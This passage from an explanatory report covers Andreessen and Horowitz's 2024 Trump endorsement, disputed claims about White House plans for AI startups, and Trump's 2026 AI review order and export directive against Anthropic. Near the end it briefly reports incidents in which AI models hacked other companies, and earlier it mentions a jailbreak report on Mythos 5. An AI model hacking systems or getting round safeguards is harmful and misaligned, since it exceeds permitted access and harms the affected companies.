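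Physics as a whole did not disappear. Weapons scientists could not publish much of what they learned, but other physicists worked openly on atomic nuclei and particles, and by the 1970s had built the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and most of the forces between them. The government also released much of its reactor research in the 1950s.

Horowitz is less sure that classification left physics unharmed. In February 2026 he told AWG (2026), in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, that fundamental physics had progressed startlingly slowly since the era of Einstein and von Neumann. He wondered whether officials had classified something that would have helped, though he admitted he didn't know what they had classified. His stronger point is that secrecy failed at its main purpose because the Soviet Union got the bomb's design anyway.

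This would be hard to repeat for AI. A president can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so making private research on neural networks secret would take a new act of Congress, which would face a First Amendment challenge. The closest precedent in mathematics is encryption. The United States regulated its export as a weapon until the 1990s, and researchers fought those rules in court with some success. The 2023 AI order contained no plan to classify mathematics.

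### The Washington meetings of May 2024

Andreessen told the story at least three more times over the following six months. In November 2024 he described "the most alarming meetings I've ever been in" to Joe Rogan. Legal Insurrection (2024), a conservative blog, quoted the passage, and Inside Analysis quoted it at greater length. In December he told it to the journalist Bari Weiss, whose company, The Free Press, disclosed in *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* that he and his wife were among its early investors. MRC Free Speech America (2026), part of a conservative media watchdog, later quoted more of that interview.

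In January 2025, Andreessen told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he and Horowitz had travelled to Washington in May 2024 and met very senior White House staff. Mind Matters reprinted the exchange in *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*. Horowitz gave his own version to AWG a year later.

| Telling | What officials said or thought about AI startups | What officials said about mathematics |
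|---|---|---|
| The Ben & Marc Show, July 2024 (Hetzner, Masnick) | Startups would not be important, and only a few companies could field big models | The government would classify any area it thought was heading somewhere bad |
| Andreessen to Rogan, November 2024 (Legal Insurrection, Inside Analysis) | "Don't even start startups", because the government would not permit them to succeed and would control two or three companies | Not in the quoted passage |
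| Andreessen to Weiss, December 2024 (TechCrunch, MRC Free Speech America) | "Don't fund AI startups", because the government would protect two or three big companies in a "government cocoon" | Not in the quoted passages |
| Andreessen to Douthat, January 2025 (Mind Matters) | There would be no startups, only two or three large companies under direct control | The government would classify mathematics or AI if it needed to |
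| Horowitz to AWG, February 2026 | Not in the published excerpts | "Yes, we can do that" |

The July version deserves the most weight because the hosts recorded it only about two months after the meetings. In it, Horowitz complained that White House staff thought they knew that startups wouldn't matter. That was a common forecast in 2024, when many people expected only companies with billions to spend to keep up. In the November version, the officials were refusing to permit startups to succeed, which would be a scandal in a way that a forecast would not. An investor in a tense meeting could easily hear a prediction that his companies can't compete as a threat to stop them.

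The manifesto of 5 July is also hard to reconcile with the later accounts of the meetings. It came out weeks after officials had supposedly told Andreessen and Horowitz that AI startups were finished, yet it contains only a vague complaint about regulators getting a green light. The two men may have been keeping the meetings private, but by 16 July they were quoting an official "verbatim".

The claim about mathematics became milder over time. In the July version, the official promised to classify whole areas of mathematics. In the version Andreessen gave Douthat, the government would do so only if it had to. Horowitz recalled that he raised the subject by arguing that restricting models meant outlawing mathematics, and that the official replied that the government could do that and had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s. By this account, the official was describing the government's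 powers in response to a provocative question. Horowitz's recollection makes it hard to believe that Andreessen invented the exchange. But the two men are business partners and political allies, and Horowitz's wording is much better evidence that the official was boasting than that the government had a plan to classify mathematics.

Andreessen's explanation of his motives also shifted. In July, he said the tax on unrealized gains was the final straw. By December, TechCrunch reported, the meetings had played a key role in his endorsement. He told Douthat that the threat to AI made him and Horowitz realise they had to get involved in politics. But Horowitz had announced the firm's political programme five months before they went to Washington, so the meetings could not have prompted that decision, although the October 2023 order could have. TechCrunch also noted that Andreessen had warned against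 AI regulation in a June 2023 essay.

### Altman, Buchanan and the missing officials

In their accounts, neither man named the official who talked about physics. Horowitz had listed some of the senior officials they met, but he did not attribute any of these remarks to them. TechCrunch noted that the officials' recollections of the meetings are therefore unknown.

Weiss asked Altman about the cartel story later in December 2024. He said he didn't think it was true and didn't know what Andreessen was referring to, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. Altman said he had been in a room with officials and other companies, but had never heard "anything like that". He doubted the administration was competent enough to run such a scheme.

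There is no evidence that Altman attended the May meetings, and officials may well have talked differently to the head of OpenAI than to investors in its rivals. OpenAI would presumably have been one of the two or three protected companies, so he had a reason to deny any deal but was also well placed to know about one. His answer is decent evidence that nobody had offered OpenAI such an arrangement, but weak evidence about what an official said to Andreessen.

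Ben Buchanan, Biden's White House adviser on AI, defended the policy in a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times. He said the administration had been building a foundation for technology that would arrive after it left office, and that officials should understand what they are doing before they act. In Klein's summary of Buchanan's case, the government had done very little to hold AI back and had asked only for safety data. Buchanan was defending his own work, but the order's text largely supports him. His general description of the policy still doesn't settle what a colleague said in private.

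The documents contradict the idea that the Biden administration had adopted a policy of banning AI startups, but they don't rule out that an official threatened a ban. Andreessen told Douthat that officials meant to carry out the plan while Biden was in office and into a second term. Biden left office without banning AI startups, and there was no second term to show whether officials would have tried. Two participants agree that somebody brought up classified physics. Andreessen is the only source for the warning not to fund startups, and the earliest version of the story suggests a less sinister reading.

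### The story returns in March 2026

Sacks brought up the Weiss interview again on 1 March 2026, two days after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using technology from Anthropic, an AI company that had tried to limit military uses of its models. Sacks called Andreessen's account "True" and added that the Biden AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. His post drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America.

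Some of Biden's AI officials had joined Anthropic, including Elizabeth Kelly, who had run the government's AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had worked at the National Security Council. But Sacks held no government post in May 2024 and offered no evidence about what happened in the meetings, so his "True" is not firsthand confirmation. MRC Free Speech America went further and wrote that Anthropic had hired the officials behind the plan, which nobody can check without knowing who those officials were. By June the Trump administration was itself restricting the release of AI models.

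## The public reaction, and how it changed with Trump's AI policy (July 2024 to December 2026)

The endorsement episode came out nearly two years before those restrictions. People first argued about whether startup policy could justify backing Trump at all.

### Silicon Valley takes sides

The day after the episode, David Sacks posted a list of 17 Trump supporters from technology and finance, including Andreessen and Horowitz, and added, "Come on in, the water's warm" (Fortune, 2024). Some of them described a social backlash. Shaun Maguire of the venture firm Sequoia Capital, who had announced a $300,000 gift to Trump's campaign, told Fortune (2024) that he had lost many friends over it. In November, Hetzner (2024) reported that Andreessen had complained that some Silicon Valley hosts no longer invited him to dinner.

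Biden left the race on 21 July, five days after the endorsement, and Democrats turned to Vice President Kamala Harris. Two days later Leslie Feinzaig, who runs a small venture fund, asked online who would join her in "VCs for democracy". She told Fortune (2024) she wanted to make clear that Musk, Sacks and Andreessen did not speak for the whole industry. The group launched on 31 July as VCs for Kamala. More than 200 investors, founders and technology leaders had pledged to vote for Harris, according to Axios' *More than 200 venture capitalists pledge support to Kamala Harris* (2024). Those who pledged included Mark Cuban, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and the investor Vinod Khosla.

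The signers called themselves "pro-business" and described democracy as the backbone of the nation, in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Harris rakes in significant support from group of venture capitalists* (2024). They also said Silicon Valley would collapse without "strong, trustworthy institutions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley Heavyweights Back Harris to Counter GOP Uptick* (2024). One signer, Bradley Tusk, told Michigan Public (2024) the election wasn't about which candidate would earn the industry more money. Neither list shows what most investors thought, since people chose whether to add their names.

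### Can one issue decide a presidential vote?

Elizabeth Lopatto made the main objection at length in *The moral bankruptcy of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, an essay for The Verge. Andreessen had conceded on the podcast that his and Horowitz's complaints about Biden had nothing to do with "the big issues that people care about". Lopatto replied that a donor cannot fund only part of a candidate's agenda. In her view, money given for the sake of crypto, AI and lower taxes also supported mass deportations, attacks on abortion rights and possibly attacks on democracy.

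The founders had answered this in advance with their rule of judging politicians on technology alone. Many political groups, such as gun-rights groups and teachers' unions, also back candidates on their own subject and leave other subjects to other groups. Andreessen and Horowitz also thought their issue was important, since their manifesto tied national strength to startups. Andreessen's concession was about how most voters rank the issue.

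This rule works better for Congress than for the presidency. A committee that backs hundreds of candidates can support friendly members of both parties, and no single member can do much damage outside the committee's subject. A president runs the whole executive branch, and Trump had tried to overturn the result of the 2020 election. Startups need courts that enforce contracts and officials who apply rules evenly, so even an investor who cares only about startups has to consider how a candidate treats those institutions. The VCs for Kamala pledge raised that issue. The podcast compared the candidates on taxes, crypto and AI but did not address it.

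Lopatto found another gap that lies entirely within the founders' own test. The manifesto called for more highly skilled immigrants, but she noted that the hosts mentioned immigration only once, when describing the chart Trump had turned to look at as the gunman fired. In the 2018 fiscal year, during Trump's first term, the government refused almost 25 per cent of applications for H-1B visas, which many foreign engineers use, up from about 13 per cent the year before. The rate fell to 2 per cent by 2022, after courts threw out several of his administration's rules. Lopatto asked the firm's publicist why the podcast had skipped the subject and got no reply.

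Critics disagreed about why Andreessen and Horowitz had endorsed Trump. Hendrix (2024), in *Silicon Valley Leaders Cast Their Lot With Donald Trump*, asked three guests on Tech Policy Press's podcast about their motives. Karpf attributed the endorsement to the firm's investments, as he had the manifesto. Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, agreed that money mattered but thought the two men sincerely believed that entrepreneurs drive all progress. He also thought they were hurt that officials no longer treated them as visionaries. The writer Elizabeth Spiers tied them to the neo-reactionary movement, which would replace democracy with rule by something like a chief executive.

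Spiers had the least evidence for her view. Lopatto pointed out that Andreessen listed Nick Land, one of the movement's main writers, among the "patron saints" of his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. But Andreessen alone wrote that essay, and a list of influences is weak evidence of what he wants done with the American government. Farrell's explanation fits the podcast better, because the hosts spent so much of it discussing who had and hadn't agreed to meet them.

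### Donations to Trump and a gift to Harris

The founders did not say in July which pro-Trump group they would fund. Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley's Andreessen, Horowitz Give Millions to Trump* (2024) reported that federal filings in October showed each had given $2.5 million to a super PAC. Andreessen had given another $844,600, the legal limit, to Trump's campaign and the Republican Party. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the super PAC was Right for America, which spent mostly in Arizona, Georgia and Pennsylvania. Its biggest backers, the former Marvel chairman Isaac Perlmutter and his wife Laura, had given $25 million that year. The founders' $5.8 million was about an eighth of what their firm had given Fairshake by the end of May, so their endorsement probably mattered more to Trump than their money.

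On 4 October, Horowitz told employees by email that he and his wife Felicia would make a "significant" donation to Harris's campaign, as Axios' *Scoop* (2024) first reported. In a passage CNBC (2024) quoted, he wrote that they had known Harris for more than ten years and were giving "as a result of our friendship". *Ben Horowitz will donate to Harris campaign after Trump support* (Carson and McBride, 2024) also treated it as the couple's own gift. The amount is less clear. LittleSis, a database of political and business ties, lists $2.5 million from Horowitz to Black PAC, a Democratic-leaning group, but does not link it to his promise.

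The gift is hard to reconcile with the firm's rule. Horowitz had said in July that Trump was the right choice for Little Tech, and in October he gave money to Trump's opponent because she was a friend. The Trump donations were also personal, which weakens the possible defence that the rule governs only the firm's politics and that a married couple may give to whomever they like. A sceptic could also note that Horowitz would have a friend in the White House whoever won.

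One week after Trump's victory, Andreessen and Horowitz released *Trump is About to Change Everything For Tech Startups* (2024). Andreessen compared the result to having a "boot off the throat" and said he woke up happier every morning, according to Hoodline's *Hallelujah ... Really Good for Tech* (2024). Horowitz said crypto founders were telling him they could finally build their products. The show notes also list bipartisan support and "the rightful role of regulation" as topics.

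### The agenda under Trump

Andreessen quickly became an adviser to Trump. After the election, the host of the Hoover Institution's interview programme said Andreessen was spending half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home, advising Trump and his circle. Pixel Envy's *‘Marc Andreessen Is a Traitor’* quotes a later Washington Post report that called him a Trump adviser and covered his messages to a group chat that included White House officials. One White House official, Sriram Krishnan, had been a partner at a16z. In November 2025 Andreessen and Horowitz hosted Sacks, by then a White House adviser, for an episode that a16z's *David Sacks* (2025) describes as exposing the "regulatory capture playbook" of certain AI companies.

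The firm's policy staff turned the manifesto into a narrower programme for AI. In *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Perault and McCune (2025) repeated the founders' case for regulating uses of AI rather than models. They also wanted to protect open-source AI and discussed how to divide powers between Washington and the states.

Most of the money soon went to the dispute over state AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such rules from a budget bill. The following month a16z and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new super PAC modelled on Fairshake. Fortune (2025) reported that Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, told followers that bad policy would risk "ceding the future of AI".

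Andreessen and Horowitz had each given the super PAC $12.5 million by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that they and their firm then supplied all $25 million the super PAC raised in the first quarter of 2026. By April, the super PAC and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) linked the spending to the industry's campaign against a "growing patchwork of state rules".

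A patchwork of state laws can hurt a small company more than a large one, because each law costs about the same to read and follow regardless of the company's size. But California's 2025 law on the most powerful models puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Overriding that law would help OpenAI far more directly than a startup with a dozen employees. The firm has a better case against laws that reach smaller companies, such as Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms.

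The White House sided with the industry. It issued an order seeking a single national framework, and the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Members of both parties published a draft bill in June 2026 that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

Trump's changes to skilled immigration went against the manifesto by making it harder for the smallest companies to hire foreign engineers. In September 2025 he issued an order, initially lasting twelve months, that required employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker they brought in from abroad. Google can absorb that, but a startup hiring five engineers from abroad would owe $500,000 before paying any salaries. The government also began to favour better-paid applicants in the visa lottery, which puts companies that pay partly in shares at a disadvantage.

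### The June 2026 order

Trump first revoked Biden's AI order, as the founders had hoped. By spring 2026, however, new models were much better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and Lewis Brisbois, another law firm, says their emergence prompted a change of policy. Trump pulled one version of a new order because it might hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. He signed another version on 2 June. *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (Austin and Barsky, 2026) called it a notable shift for an administration that had favoured "a nearly hands-off approach".

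The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a system for reviewing powerful models:

- Agencies would develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.
- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
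- Developers could choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners.
- Developers and the government would together select the partners that got early access.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. On paper, Trump's order demanded less from developers than Biden's, which made reports mandatory. But it asked more of volunteers, who would hand over the model itself. Any company could work out whether it had crossed Biden's compute threshold, but a startup cannot run the classified test under Trump's order itself and would have to ask the government.

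The government's role in choosing partners should have worried Andreessen and Horowitz too. Early access to the best model is a commercial advantage, and a company with lobbyists in Washington is more likely to be chosen than a new one. The order does name rural hospitals and community banks among the organisations that agencies should help, in an attempt to spread some of the benefit.

### Anthropic switches off its models

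Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a mandatory export control directive from the government covering its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had to cut off access to them for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it, even within the United States.

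CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. Fable had hundreds of millions of users, and a company that sells software online does not normally know its users' citizenship. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) also reported that the department had used its export powers.

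Within two weeks of disclaiming mandatory licensing in its order of 2 June, the administration imposed a licence requirement on two models under older export laws. The order did not prevent this because section 3(c) says only that the section itself creates no licensing power, and it does not change those laws.

According to RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, the department reportedly acted after Amazon gave officials a report on a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), which raised fears that China could gain access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes that the finding was serious. The company said it had seen only a narrow technique that exposed minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block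 unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Officials had given it no written details of their concern.

The ban ended in stages. In late June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, he wrote that exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Anthropic then restored worldwide access to Fable. In return the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back, according to DW.

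### OpenAI waits for a green light

No comparable directive to OpenAI is publicly known. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reported that the company first limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners after the administration pressed it to stagger the release. OpenAI opened the model to the public on 9 July, after saying that government leaders had given it a green light. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but did not list them. He thought government testing was good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick".

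The law did not require OpenAI to cooperate. But its executives had just watched a competitor lose its best products for more than two weeks, so a request from the same officials put considerable pressure on them.

The framework due by 1 August clarified little. The White House went over a draft with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on 4 August and had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Some smaller companies attended, but startups that did not attend could not read the standard their next models might have to meet. Participation remained voluntary. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

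By July 2026, two leading companies had waited for Washington's approval. Sacks had predicted that reporting rules would lead to this, but no such rule had come first. The companies waited weeks rather than the years he had feared.

### Access or capability?

Masnick, writing on the technology site Techdirt, saw these events as more proof that the founders had cared about access rather than policy. He argued that Trump had gone much further than Biden in controlling powerful models, and that Andreessen and Horowitz, who had denounced Biden for less, stayed quiet.

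Dean Ball, who had worked on Trump's original AI policy in the White House, was just as critical of the results. In a passage Masnick quotes, he wrote that the June order had in effect created compulsory licensing and that even the administration did not know what a company had to do to pass. He expected officials to refuse every broad release until they had a standard. That was too pessimistic, as they soon began approving releases without a public standard, though nobody outside the talks could say what had satisfied them.

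But by Masnick's account, Ball blamed AI's growing capabilities rather than a grab for power. He thought they were starting to create the dangers that pessimists had predicted. Masnick calls this the charitable reading. The timing supports it, as does officials' decision to hold back OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which hostility to Anthropic alone would not explain. Forlini reported that OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, and that Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents. Those disclosures came too late to explain the June directive, but they made worries about AI's dangers much harder to dismiss.

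Horowitz could defend himself with Ball's explanation, since he had wanted regulation to wait for a real problem and by 2026 there was one. But Biden's reporting rules were meant to give officials early notice of such a change, which weakens that defence. The explanation also doesn't support the firm's principle of regulating uses of AI rather than models, since the June directive restricted two models before anyone had shown that a criminal had used them.

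Masnick's argument from silence is weaker than his account of the policy. He found no public sign that either founder regretted his choice, but a single-issue voter judges the whole record on that issue. By mid-2026 Trump's agencies had dropped much of the crypto enforcement the two men hated, and Biden's tax on unrealized gains was no longer under consideration. They could dislike the treatment of Anthropic and still think they had chosen correctly. Andreessen's new seat on the Defense Policy Board also gave him reasons to keep any complaints private. Even Calacanis, Masnick's main source on access, said that businesspeople value access because it lets them shape policy.
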